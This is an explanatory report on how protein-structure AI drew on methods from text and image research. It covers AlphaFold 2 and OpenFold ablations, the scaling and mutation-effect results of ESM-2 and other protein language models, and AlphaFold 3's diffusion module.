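Jumper and colleagues don't report a version of AlphaFold 2 with no attention anywhere, so their results don't show that it could have done without attention. Networks with only triangle attention and networks with only the multiplicative update, which doesn't use attention, both predicted structures with high accuracy, although networks with both did better. But this experiment changed only how the network processed the pair table. A network without triangle attention still used attention along the rows and columns of the alignment in every block, and again in the structure module. The team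 had also developed the multiplicative update as a substitute for an attention operation that already worked, so researchers who had never heard of attention might not have found it. *Is attention all you need for protein folding?* describes a later model, SimpleFold, which drops the processing of pairs and relies on standard attention.

The best evidence that attention mattered comes from comparisons with the convolutions it replaced. Six months to a year into the project, the network used both attention and convolutions to process residue pairs. Someone deleted the convolutional layers without replacing them, and the smaller network was more accurate on proteins held back from training. Jumper calls this unusual and suspects that the convolutions were hindering the network. A likely reason is that a convolution favours neighbouring cells in the table of residue pairs, whereas the cell for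 residues i and j has geometric links to cells all along row i and column j.

The project's history also supports this. In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) describes an experiment from about October 2018 in which the team fed the first AlphaFold's distance predictions into an early structure module. The result was about 2 GDT points worse than the published system. The team then started again on evolutionary data, using axial attention and training the network to fill in hidden residues, and the new network was better almost immediately. Because two things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from attention.

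Attention therefore looks harder to replace than residual networks were, though nobody has tested this directly. The 2017 transformer paper may have mattered less than the wider line of work on attention. Translation researchers had used attention since 2014, and *Attention Is All You Need* describes its version as identical to existing dot-product attention except for the scaling factor. Without the transformer, protein researchers could still have tried the earlier forms, which also came from translation research.

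### Sequences and structures

The sequence collections BFD and MGnify consist largely of metagenomic data, which biologists obtain by sequencing all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater without growing the organisms in it. DeepMind and its collaborators assembled BFD, which covers 2.2 billion sequences in about 66 million families. Withholding both collections lowered AlphaFold 2's score by 6.1 GDT points. That was more than twice the drop from removing invariant point attention alone, but about half the drop from removing both invariant point attention and recycling.

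These figures aren't quite comparable, because the team retrained the network after removing parts of it but not after withholding sequences. Even without those sequences, AlphaFold 2 still had its other sequence databases. The 6.1 points therefore measure what some extra sequences add to an already trained network, and evolutionary data as a whole must be worth much more.

But better data can't explain AlphaFold 2's lead over its competitors at CASP14. The PDB was open to everyone, and several other CASP teams used BFD, which was public. AlphaFold 2 also didn't learn from many more experimental structures than its predecessor. It used only those released by the end of April 2018, and Jumper says the two systems had the same training data. He must mean the experimental structures, because AlphaFold 2 also learned from its own predictions and used sequence databases from as late as January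 2020.

In *OpenFold* (2024), Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold 2, including the training code that DeepMind hadn't released. Their full version matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy on nearly 200 recent proteins from CAMEO. To find out how many structures the design needs, they then retrained the network on random samples of the roughly 132,000 distinct protein chains in its training set. They left out self-distillation so that no information could leak in from the full set. They measured accuracy by lDDT, on a scale from 0 to 1, using one carbon atom per residue.

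| Training chains | Share of the full set | lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| About 132,000 | 100% | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 7.6% | above 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.76% | 0.64 |

The first AlphaFold had a median score of 0.62 at CASP13. A network with AlphaFold 2's design scored slightly higher after training on less than 1% of the available chains. The smaller runs also lasted only about 7,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 for the full run scored in the table.

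Ahdritz and colleagues also removed whole kinds of structure from the training data. Biologists sort proteins into more than a thousand topologies by how their helices and strands are arranged and connected. The next table gives the average scores on the CAMEO proteins for models trained on only some topologies or mainly on one kind of local structure.

| Training set | lDDT |
|---|---|
| All available topologies | 0.81 |
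| Half of them | 0.79 |
| A tenth | 0.68 |
| A twentieth | 0.57 |
| Mainly helices | 0.69 |
| Mainly strands | 0.71 |

Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. The network scored 0.57 when trained on about 2,000 chains from a twentieth of the topologies, but 0.64 when trained on 1,000 chains chosen at random. It could still generalize to unfamiliar structures. After training mainly on proteins made of helices, or mainly on proteins made of strands, it scored above 0.7 on proteins that contained both.

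### Jumper's one per cent comparison

Jumper cited the OpenFold study in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, saying that AlphaFold 2 trained on 1 per cent of the PDB was more accurate than the first AlphaFold, and that the ideas in the newer system were "worth a clean 100 x in data". He described the reduced set as about 15,000 structures out of 150,000, which would be 10 per cent. In the study, the sample that narrowly outperformed the first AlphaFold had 1,000 chains, which is consistent with his percentage but not his count.

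The comparison is weaker than he suggests. The scores of 0.64 and 0.62 come from different proteins, so the gap of 0.02 may mean only that one set was easier. Ahdritz and colleagues also warn that lDDT misses some weaknesses of networks with so little training, such as their failure to learn the rarer kinds of local structure. The factor of 100 depends on how one counts. Senior and colleagues trained the first AlphaFold on 29,427 domains, about 30 times the 1,000 chains, though a chain can contain several domains.

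The study reduced only the number of training structures. The network still received full alignments from databases containing billions of sequences, and some of those databases were newer than the ones available for CASP13. The experiment shows that AlphaFold 2 can learn from few structures if it has plenty of sequences, so researchers in a field with little data of either kind can't expect the same result.

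Even with these reservations, a much better design made up for many missing structures. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the protein-specific parts. Jumper treats AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods with more data and computation beat designs that build in human knowledge. He says its designers did so much specialised work because their data were limited. But AlphaFold 2 differed from its predecessor in both its borrowed and its specialised techniques. To separate their effects, somebody would have to train an ordinary transformer on the same 1,000 chains and compare the results, which Ahdritz and colleagues didn't do.

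Jumper's account of the work is better evidence for his view than the 1 per cent figure. He says the first AlphaFold used an off-the-shelf network from computer vision, with the protein-specific parts wrapped around it. For AlphaFold 2, the team redesigned the network itself, and the most important changes were to which parts exchanged information and how. They tested many ideas, most of which failed. Attention came from general-purpose research, but the team had to work on proteins to discover that the network should connect the three sides of a triangle.

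After reading the AlphaFold 2 paper, AlQuraishi estimated that academic researchers would have taken at least five or six years to match the system. A friend had earlier guessed two years. AlQuraishi had expected DeepMind to have relied on enormous computing power, but found that careful engineering had made much of it unnecessary. He thought universities would struggle most to match the company's professional software engineers, even if governments bought them more computers.

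## Protein language models and ESMFold, 2018–2026

While learning to predict structures, AlphaFold 2 also learned to fill in hidden residues. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, trained a network on that second task alone. Their ESM (evolutionary scale modeling) models learn from amino-acid sequences alone, much as a text model learns from sentences. Few methods have moved from text to proteins with so little change. The ESM team also adopted the expectation from text research that larger models keep getting better, and later studies have tested how far this holds for proteins.

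### From hidden words to hidden residues

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer on unlabelled text by hiding some of the words and having it predict them from the words on both sides. After a little further training with one extra output layer, the network set new records on eleven language tasks. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT hides 15 per cent of the tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its training originally included a second task, judging whether one sentence follows another, which later researchers dropped because it made little difference.

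According to Facebook AI Research's documentation for its code, Alexander Rives and colleagues at Facebook posted the first paper on a transformer protein language model in 2019. The review *Generative models for protein sequence modeling* describes the model simply as BERT trained on 250 million protein sequences.

Protein language models have a much smaller vocabulary than text models. Those in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) use 29 symbols: the 20 standard amino acids, five codes for rare or uncertain ones, and four markers, such as those for the start of a chain or a hidden position.

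The best-known ESM models belong to the second generation, ESM-2, which Lin, Akin and colleagues (2022) introduced in July 2022 in *Language models of protein sequences at the scale of evolution*. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Predictive and Generative Models of Protein Sequence and Structure* (2024), gives a fuller account and describes ESM-2 as a BERT-style transformer with small modifications. The training program selects 15 per cent of the residues in each sequence. Of these, it replaces 80 per cent with a mask token and 10 per cent with random amino acids, and leaves the remaining 10 per cent unchanged. The network has to predict the original residue at each selected position.

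The loss for one residue is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer:

loss = −ln p(correct residue | visible residues)

Suppose the program hides a leucine, and the network gives leucine a probability of 0.40, isoleucine 0.25, proline 0.01, and the other amino acids the rest. The loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. Now add two more hidden residues, again with invented numbers:

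| Hidden residue | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leucine | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Glycine | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Lysine | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The average loss is 2.07. Researchers usually report the perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, here e^2.07 = 7.9. This means the network's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely amino acids at each position. A perfect network would have a perplexity of 1, and one that gave all twenty amino acids the same probability would have a perplexity of 20.

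### Contacts in the attention maps

This training uses no structural data, but filling in hidden residues, as in AlphaFold 2, teaches the network to link positions that change together. *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020) found that these links appear in the attention weights.

Each of the transformer's parallel attention operations is called a head. For a protein of L residues, it produces an L-by-L table of how much every residue draws on every other. To get contacts from the tables, the researchers first make each one symmetrical, since a contact between i and j is the same as one between j and i. They then correct for residues that receive a lot of attention from everywhere. Finally they combine the heads with a simple formula:

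p(contact between i and j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σ βₕ aₕ(i, j)))

Here aₕ(i, j) is the corrected attention between i and j in head h, and the β values are weights fitted to proteins of known structure. With β₀ = −4 and two useful heads weighted 10 and 6, a pair with attention values of 0.5 and 0.1 gets −4 + 5 + 0.6 = 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83. If the first value were 0.05, the probability would be 0.05. The fitting penalises large weights, so most heads contribute nothing.

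The team fitted this formula on only 20 proteins, far too few to learn how proteins fold, so the information about contacts must have come from the training on sequences. The choice of proteins hardly matters. When Lin refitted the formula on 20 different samples of 20 proteins, the precision of the contacts averaged 0.43, with a standard deviation of only 0.003. Rao and colleagues report that in 2020 the largest protein language models already beat a leading method that inferred contacts from alignments without training on structures.

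*MSA Transformer* describes a language model that processes alignments. The model has 100 million parameters (weights) and was trained to fill in hidden residues across 26 million alignments. It predicted contacts much more accurately than single-sequence models with 650 million parameters. A copy of the ESM documentation at Ecosyste.ms lists the alignment model's precision as 57 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for ESM-1b, the 650-million-parameter model that preceded ESM-2.

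### From 8 million to 15 billion parameters

Lin and colleagues trained ESM-2 at six sizes, each four to five times larger than the last. They used sequences from UniRef, a database that clusters similar protein sequences so that researchers can avoid near-duplicates. Over a full training run, the network processed about 65 million different sequences, most of them many times.

To measure how much the models had learned about structure, the team froze each one and attached AlphaFold 2's structure module. They trained the module on experimental structures to turn the language model's internal numbers into coordinates. The table in Lin's thesis compares the six models after the same number of training steps. Contact precision is the fraction of the top L predicted long-range contacts that are correct, as in the Chicago group's tests.

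| Parameters | Perplexity | Contact precision | TM-score, CASP14 | TM-score, CAMEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 10.45 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 35 million | 9.12 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 150 million | 8.00 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 650 million | 7.23 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 3 billion | 6.73 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 15 billion | 6.37 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

All the measures improve together as the models grow. Across the models Lin tested, the correlation between perplexity and TM-score is −0.99 on the CASP14 proteins and −1.00 on the CAMEO ones. A network that guesses hidden residues better therefore also holds more information about structure, even though nobody trained it to predict structure.

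The gains from adding parameters shrank as the models grew. Contact precision rose by 0.13 from 8 million to 35 million parameters, but by only 0.01 from 3 billion to 15 billion. Longer training was nearly as good as greater size. After the full 500,000 training steps, the 3-billion model matched the 15-billion model on contacts and on the CAMEO proteins, though the larger model scored 0.03 higher on CASP14. The 15-billion model had trained on 512 graphics processors for 60 days, twice as long as the 3-billion model, and the team stopped it at 270,000 steps for lack of computing power.

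Again, results vary a lot around the average. Predictions for some proteins improve abruptly at a particular model size. The error for the CASP14 protein T1056, for example, changed little up to 3 billion parameters, then fell from 4.0 ångströms to 2.6 at 15 billion. Predictions for proteins with many relatives in the training data stopped improving at smaller model sizes, while those for proteins with few relatives were still improving at the largest.

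### ESMFold

ESMFold, which Lin and colleagues built on ESM-2, predicts a protein's structure from a single sequence, without an alignment. It passes the sequence through the 3-billion-parameter language model, whose parameters stay fixed. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every residue. ESMFold averages these lists across all the layers, with learned weights, and uses the result where AlphaFold 2 would use its MSA table.

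The rest of ESMFold's design comes mostly from AlphaFold 2. A trunk of 48 blocks revises one table for the sequence and another for the residue pairs. The pair table initially contains only how far apart the residues are along the chain. Since there is only one sequence, ordinary attention along the chain replaces AlphaFold 2's attention along the rows and columns of an alignment. The triangle operations, structure module and main losses are unchanged. The team trained ESMFold on about 325,000 experimental structures and another 12 million that they had predicted with AlphaFold 2.

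ESMFold combines a method developed for text with components that DeepMind designed for proteins. Lin reports ablations on a smaller version with eight trunk blocks, which scored 0.74 lDDT on the CAMEO proteins. The score fell to 0.58 without the language model and to 0.66 without the trunk. Leaving out the AlphaFold 2 predictions or the triangle operations lowered the score by only 0.01 to 0.04.

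The TM-scores also show the trunk's value. With only a structure module attached, the fully trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.52 on CASP14 and 0.72 on CAMEO. ESMFold, built on a model of the same size, scored 0.68 and 0.83. Its 0.16 gain on CASP14 is about as large as the gain from scaling the language model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, although the extra training structures may account for part of ESMFold's improvement.

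Lin compared ESMFold with AlphaFold 2 and with RoseTTAFold, a similar alignment-based network from an academic group. All three had been trained only on structures released before May 2020 and were tested on newer ones.

| System | TM-score, CAMEO | TM-score, CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| ESMFold, single sequence | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| RoseTTAFold with alignments | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| AlphaFold 2 with alignments and templates | 0.88 | 0.85 |

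If AlphaFold 2 gets only the single sequence, its average score on CASP14 proteins drops to around 0.3, well below ESMFold's. Lin notes that this comparison is somewhat artificial because DeepMind never trained AlphaFold 2 to work without an alignment. But it does show that the language model supplies information that AlphaFold 2 gets from the alignment.

ESMFold's language model appears to store in its weights much the same evolutionary information that an alignment provides. ESMFold does well on proteins for which the language model has a low perplexity. On the 18 CASP14 proteins with a perplexity below 7, its score was within 0.03 of AlphaFold 2's on average, but it did far worse on T1074, where the perplexity was 16.6. On the eight CAMEO proteins on which the assessors' servers did worst, ESMFold scored 0.45 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.62. Those proteins had small alignments, with a median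 of about 330 sequences, compared with more than 21,000 for the easy ones. The language model seems to need related proteins in its training data, even though it needs no alignment at prediction time.

ESMFold's clear advantage is speed. On one graphics processor, it predicts the structure of a 384-residue protein in 14.2 seconds, six times faster than a single AlphaFold 2 network, and for short proteins it is about 60 times faster. These timings leave out the search for related sequences, which ESMFold skips. That search can take AlphaFold 2 more than ten minutes, or under a minute with a faster but less sensitive method.

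The team used this speed to predict 617 million structures from metagenomic sequences in two weeks on about 2,000 processors, according to *Predicting protein folding from single sequences with Meta AI ESM-2* (Jackson, 2023). Lin puts the work at 28,000 processor-days on uniform hardware, or about four seconds per protein. *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model* (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2022) reports high confidence for about 225 million of the predictions. In a sample of a million of these, about one in eight had no close match among experimental structures. Few of the predictions have been checked in a laboratory.

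### Scaling laws from text

The reason for training a protein model with 15 billion parameters came from text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes how a text model's loss falls as its size, data or computation grows. When data are plentiful, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N as follows:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

N_c and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. If α were 0.1, every tenfold increase in size would multiply the loss by 10^−0.1, or 0.79. According to the formula, the loss keeps falling as size increases, but each further reduction by the same factor requires another tenfold increase.

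Under such a law, each fourfold or fivefold increase in size should cut the loss by about the same percentage. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so we can check this prediction against the ESM-2 table. The five increases in size cut the loss by 5.8, 5.9, 4.9, 3.6 and 2.9 per cent. Every increase helped, but the later ones helped less than the law predicts. This isn't a clean test, because the larger models may have needed more training steps or more data than they got.

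Serrano and colleagues looked for a scaling law directly by training models of 5 million to 650 million parameters on up to 20.8 billion tokens, using each sequence only once. They estimated that the best model size grows with computation C as C^0.27, and the best amount of data as C^0.71. With ten times the computation, the best model would therefore be 1.9 times as large and trained on 5.1 times as much data.

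They also found that every model stopped improving at a loss of about 2.4, whatever its size. A model with 35 million parameters reached a perplexity of 11.43 after an hour on one processor. The published figures were 10.98 for the largest ESM-2 and 10.81 for the 100-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM. If that comparison is fair, nearly all the computation used for the giant models was wasted.

There are good reasons to doubt the strong version of this claim. Serrano and colleagues took the figure for ESM-2 from another paper instead of running the model on their own test proteins. Their floor of 2.4 corresponds to a perplexity of 11, and in Lin's tests all six sizes of ESM-2 got below that on sequences held out from training. ESM-2 went over its data many times, so the floor may result from training in a single pass. It may also reflect differences between the test sets. Another of their fits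 implies that the best use of 10^17 arithmetic operations is a model with 50 billion parameters, which could process only about a thousand proteins with that many operations. They concede that some of the fits were uninformative.

*Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, a larger study, suggests that data is the problem. Its team trained more than 300 models of up to 10.7 billion parameters. Repeating the standard UniRef sequences led to diminishing returns in models trained to predict the next residue and overfitting in models trained to predict hidden residues. To avoid the plateau, the team added metagenomic sequences, bringing the total to 939 million. This evidence suggests that protein models follow scaling laws of a kind, but only while they have enough varied sequences to train on. Companies that train models on text can find new data more easily.

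*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that protein models follow a power law closely, that they still look undertrained even after far more training than a text model of the same size would need, and that further scaling should bring substantial gains. But the review relies mostly on the loss as its measure, and a lower loss is useful to biologists only if it leads to better answers to biological questions.

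### Predicting the effects of mutations

One such question is what a mutation does to a protein. Laboratories can make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works, for instance how strongly it binds its target or how fast cells carrying it grow. According to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), the ProteinGym benchmark collects 217 sets of these measurements for substitutions, covering millions of variants.

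A protein language model can rank the variants without training on any of the measurements. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the usual method. The program hides the residue in question and compares the probabilities of the mutant and the original:

score = ln p(mutant) − ln p(original)

In the earlier example, the network gave leucine a probability of 0.40, isoleucine 0.25 and proline 0.01. Replacing leucine with isoleucine scores ln(0.25 / 0.40) = −0.47, and replacing it with proline scores −3.69, so the network predicts that proline does more harm. The benchmark compares the network's ranking of all the variants with the laboratory's by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

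On this test the largest models aren't the best. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why performance declines beyond a certain size. It notes that ESM-2 does better with 650 million or 3 billion parameters than with 15 billion, and that the 3-billion version of xTrimoPGLM beats its larger versions. The pattern seems to be general. The blogger arogozhnikov (2026), summarising an analysis by Pascal Notin, one of ProteinGym's creators, writes that the performance of several model families levels off after 1 billion parameters and gets worse after 5 billion.

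Small models can also come surprisingly close to large ones. Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* describes a model that a group at Genentech trained in 24 processor-hours. It ranked mutations about as well as the 3-billion-parameter ESM model, which had used more than 15,000 times as much processor time. *From Words to Amino Acids* scored ESM-2's predictions layer by layer and found that the pattern changed at around 650 million parameters. Smaller models improved fairly steadily through their layers, while larger ones made most of their gains by the middle layers and improved little after that.

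A protein language model can get better at predicting residues while getting worse at predicting the effects of mutations. Hou and colleagues found that a model's size, its training data and chance can all bias the probability it gives a sequence, making that probability a worse measure of how well the protein works. A sequence may be probable because it works, or because biologists have sequenced many close relatives of the organism it came from. Suppose a very large model has nearly memorised a protein and gives the original leucine at one position a probability of 0.999. This gives it a very low loss at that position, but the remaining 0.001, split among the other nineteen amino acids, may be a poor guide to which of them the protein would tolerate.

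Carlin complains that people report the benchmark as a single average over experiments that measure very different things, from binding to growth. Some of the experiments test how well a protein binds a new molecule about which the language model has no information. A decline in the average could therefore hide steady improvement on the experiments that suit the method. Still, people who want to predict the effects of mutations currently have little reason to use a 15-billion-parameter model.

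### More sequences or more measurements

In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested whether more training data, rather than a larger model, might improve results. They used 14 versions of a small model called AMPLIFY, identical except that each was trained on the sequences UniRef held in a different year from 2011 to 2024. They ran the models on 213 of the ProteinGym experiments.

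The scores rose over the whole period but fell between 2018 and 2021, even though UniRef had grown by a billion sequences. Newer entries increasingly resembled older ones, so the database's variety grew more slowly than its size. The best year's average correlation was only 0.38. When the team instead trained a simple statistical model on AMPLIFY's internal representations and the measurements for 10 per cent of a protein's variants, the correlation on the remaining variants rose to 0.52. With 80 per cent, it rose to about 0.675. These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the training and test variants could involve changes at the same position.

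Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models haven't reached saturation, since their scores still change with the sequences used for training. That inference is uncertain because each version of AMPLIFY was trained only once, and Hou and colleagues list chance among the things that affect these scores. The changes in score could mean that the models need more data, or they could be partly noise.

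The study also looked more closely at β-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics, which has many known relatives and four separate sets of measurements. The correlation of the sequence-only models rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 as the databases grew. But a model that also learned from a single earlier experiment scored about 0.6 in every year, even with the 2011 sequences. For this protein at least, adding data from one experiment helped about as much as roughly a decade of growth in the sequence databases.

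Other kinds of biological data also help. According to arogozhnikov's summary, the leading methods on ProteinGym combine alignments with three-dimensional structures, and even very simple methods of this sort beat language models with billions of parameters. Antibody models are short of more basic data, namely paired sequences for the two kinds of chain that work together in an antibody. *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models* treats data as the main limit and estimates from 15 trained models that matching the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 would take about 5.5 million paired sequences.

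### Tasks that still reward size

The decline on ProteinGym doesn't extend to every task. Hou and colleagues themselves say that scaling has worked for predicting residues and modelling structure, and ESM-2 was still improving at its largest size on proteins with few relatives. *ProtLingo* (2026), which proposes a more efficient design, acknowledges that larger conventional models generally got the highest absolute scores in its tests. But those tests include ESM-2 models of 150 million and 650 million parameters, and nearly everyone finds gains from scaling in that range.

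Developers have also kept building large models to design new proteins. ESM3, which former members of the Meta team released in 2024, has up to 98 billion parameters and works with structure and function as well as sequence. Profluent trained ProGen3 on more than 3.4 billion sequences, according to *Biology has scaling laws too* in Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter. Size may help these models in ways that ranking single mutations doesn't measure. The only convincing test is to make the proteins and see whether those from larger models work more often.

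### How much the protein models owe to text research

Besides its training task, ESM-2 took later refinements from text research, including rotary position embedding, which encodes where each token sits in a sequence. In Lin's ablation on a 150-million-parameter model, removing this embedding lowered contact precision from 0.381 to 0.365. Using an older edition of the UniRef data instead lowered it to 0.368. The newer embedding method and a few more years of sequencing data therefore made about the same small difference.

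The transformer may have been replaceable. CARP, a protein language model that uses convolutions instead of attention, scored 0.42 on CASP14 and 0.59 on CAMEO in Lin's comparison, against 0.42 and 0.64 for ESM-1b, a transformer of about the same size. BERT's training method would be harder to replace. Coupling analysis could already extract contacts from sequences, but it needed a new model for each protein family, while BERT's method let biologists use one network for all of them.

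The ESM team's work did not require a general model, and the team took no weights from a text model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 took about 8 × 10^22 operations. The models useful for predicting the effects of mutations are smaller still. Biologists who want to improve those predictions have more to gain from laboratory measurements, alignments and structures than from the techniques that let companies that build text models train larger networks.

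But the ceiling applies to only one training method. If large models do badly on mutations because the probabilities they assign stop matching how well proteins work, a different training objective might fix that without new data. Text researchers might invent it, as they did the current one, or protein researchers might do so first.

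## Image-generation methods in AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold, 2020–2026

Structure prediction took its next training method, diffusion, from image generation. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold were trained to predict a single structure as close as possible to the correct one. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, starts from random atom positions and moves them into place step by step, much as image generators turn random pixels into a picture. Diffusion let DeepMind drop most of the protein geometry in AlphaFold 2's structure module. In 2025, a team at Apple tried to remove the rest of AlphaFold's specialised design with SimpleFold.

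### Removing noise step by step

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged data. The training program takes a real example, such as the atom coordinates of a protein, and adds random noise to every number:

noisy x = x + σ × ε

Here x is a true coordinate, ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is the noise level, which varies from very small to very large. The network D receives the noisy coordinates and the noise level, and has to predict the true coordinates. The loss is the average squared error:

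loss = average of (D(noisy x, σ) − x)²

To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts the clean coordinates, and the program moves only part of the way towards them, so that the noise left over matches the next, lower level:

new x = D + (σ_next / σ) × (x − D)

Suppose a side chain flips between two positions, putting one of its atoms at a coordinate of +2 ångströms half the time and −2 the other half. During training, the program might take an example at +2, choose σ = 5 and draw ε = 0.6, which gives a noisy coordinate of 2 + (5 × 0.6) = 5.0. At this noise level, a value of 5.0 has a 69 per cent chance of having come from +2 and a 31 per cent chance of having come from −2. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is therefore (0.69 × 2) + (0.31 × −2) = 0.76. The loss for this sample is (0.76 − 2)² = 1.54.

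Now let a perfectly trained network generate the coordinate, starting from a random value of 8.0 at a noise level of 10:

| Noise level | Current coordinate | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 2.0 | – |

At high noise, the prediction is close to 0, the average of the two positions, where the atom is never found. As the noise falls, the prediction moves to one of the real positions. A start at −8.0 would have ended at −2. A network that had to minimize squared error with a single prediction would always predict 0.

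### From physics to images to proteins

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues brought diffusion into machine learning in 2015 from non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the branch of physics that covers processes such as ink spreading through water. Spreading gradually destroys a pattern, and if each step is small enough, a network can learn to reverse it. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training and showed that diffusion could generate high-quality images. In 2022 Tero Karras and colleagues worked out which noise levels and step sizes suit image generation. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), Abramson, Adler and colleagues cite the Karras paper for their method, which they call a "relatively standard diffusion approach".

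Protein researchers had started to use diffusion well before AlphaFold 3. By 2022 they were using it to generate protein structures and to fit small molecules into proteins. The best-known result was RFdiffusion, which David Baker's group at the University of Washington published in 2023. It designs new proteins, which is more like image generation than structure prediction is, because many different answers can be good. Baker's group built it by retraining their own structure predictor, RoseTTAFold, to remove noise from protein backbones, rather than by starting from an image model.

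### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and ligands (small molecules that bind to proteins, including most drugs). It represents each standard amino acid or nucleotide (a link in a DNA or RNA chain) with one token, and everything else with one token per non-hydrogen atom.

The first part of AlphaFold 3's network still resembles AlphaFold 2. It processes the MSA in four small blocks instead of 48, transfers the results to the pair representation and then discards the alignment. Another 48 blocks, called the Pairformer, update the pair representation with triangle attention and triangle multiplication, largely as AlphaFold 2 did.

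The larger change comes afterwards, where a diffusion module replaces the structure module:

| AlphaFold 2's structure module | AlphaFold 3's diffusion module |
|---|---|
| Treats each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation | Works on the coordinates of each atom |
| Describes side chains by their angles | Uses no angles |
| Uses attention that ignores the protein's overall orientation | Uses ordinary attention and learns from randomly rotated examples |
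| Needs penalties in training for impossible bonds and overlaps | Learns these rules from examples |
| Gives one answer | Can give a different answer for each random start |

Abramson and colleagues had two reasons to drop the geometry. First, they had already found that AlphaFold 2 lost only a little accuracy without most of its structure module's complexity. Second, rigid bodies and angles suit amino acids, which all have the same few backbone atoms, but not the other molecules AlphaFold 3 handles. Drugs have no such backbone, and chemists can make an enormous range of them, so the team would have needed special rules for each kind of molecule. Diffusion needs only atom coordinates, which every molecule has.

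Training with different amounts of noise also makes the network learn molecular structure at several scales. Removing a little noise requires accurate bond lengths and angles, while removing a lot requires predicting the overall arrangement of the atoms. As in the side-chain example, diffusion generates one possible structure instead of averaging several, so a group of atoms keeps a realistic shape even when its location is uncertain. An average of several locations could have bonds of impossible lengths.

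Abramson and colleagues trained the diffusion module on 48 noisy copies of each example, so a step with 256 examples gave it 12,288 structures to denoise. The network reached 97 per cent of its best score on the structure of individual chains within 20,000 steps, but took 60,000 steps to do the same for the contacts between proteins. Performance on some tasks peaked early and then declined, probably because the network had overfitted to the few examples available, so the team changed how often they sampled each kind of data.

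### Accuracy on ligands, nucleic acids and antibodies

The main ligand test was PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein–ligand structures released in 2021 or later. For this test, Abramson and colleagues trained a separate version of AlphaFold 3 on structures released up to September 2019. They aligned the predicted binding pocket with the real one and counted a prediction as correct if the ligand's atoms had a root-mean-square error below 2 ångströms.

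AlphaFold 3 was far more accurate than Vina, a standard program for docking ligands into proteins, even though Vina received the solved protein structure and AlphaFold 3 received only the protein's sequence and a description of the ligand's chemical bonds. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance about twice in ten trillion trials. AlphaFold 3 also beat RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a model from Baker's group that handles a similar range of molecules without diffusion.

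Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, report that Boltz-1, an open model with AlphaFold 3's design, placed 68 per cent of PoseBusters ligands correctly, or 46 per cent under a stricter limit of 1 ångström.

AlphaFold 3 outperformed RoseTTAFold2NA, a specialised predictor, on complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA. On RNA from CASP15, the 2022 round, it beat the best fully automated AI entry but not the best entry that used human experts. It also predicted how antibodies bind their targets significantly better than AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes. But for that comparison the team ran each model from 1,000 random starting points, instead of the typical five, and kept the top-ranked prediction. Accuracy was still rising at 1,000 for antibodies, but generally not for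 other molecules.

These results don't show how much diffusion contributed, because AlphaFold 3 also had a different trunk and was trained on a wider range of molecules. The argument for diffusion is that it made it practical to use one network for all these molecules. It hasn't been shown to make predictions for a single protein more accurate.

### Invented structure and other errors

Many proteins have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts them as long, loose ribbons, which biologists have learned to recognise. A diffusion model learns to produce realistic structures, so it tends to give these regions plausible but false compact shapes. Abramson and colleagues call this hallucination, the term language-model researchers use for invented facts.

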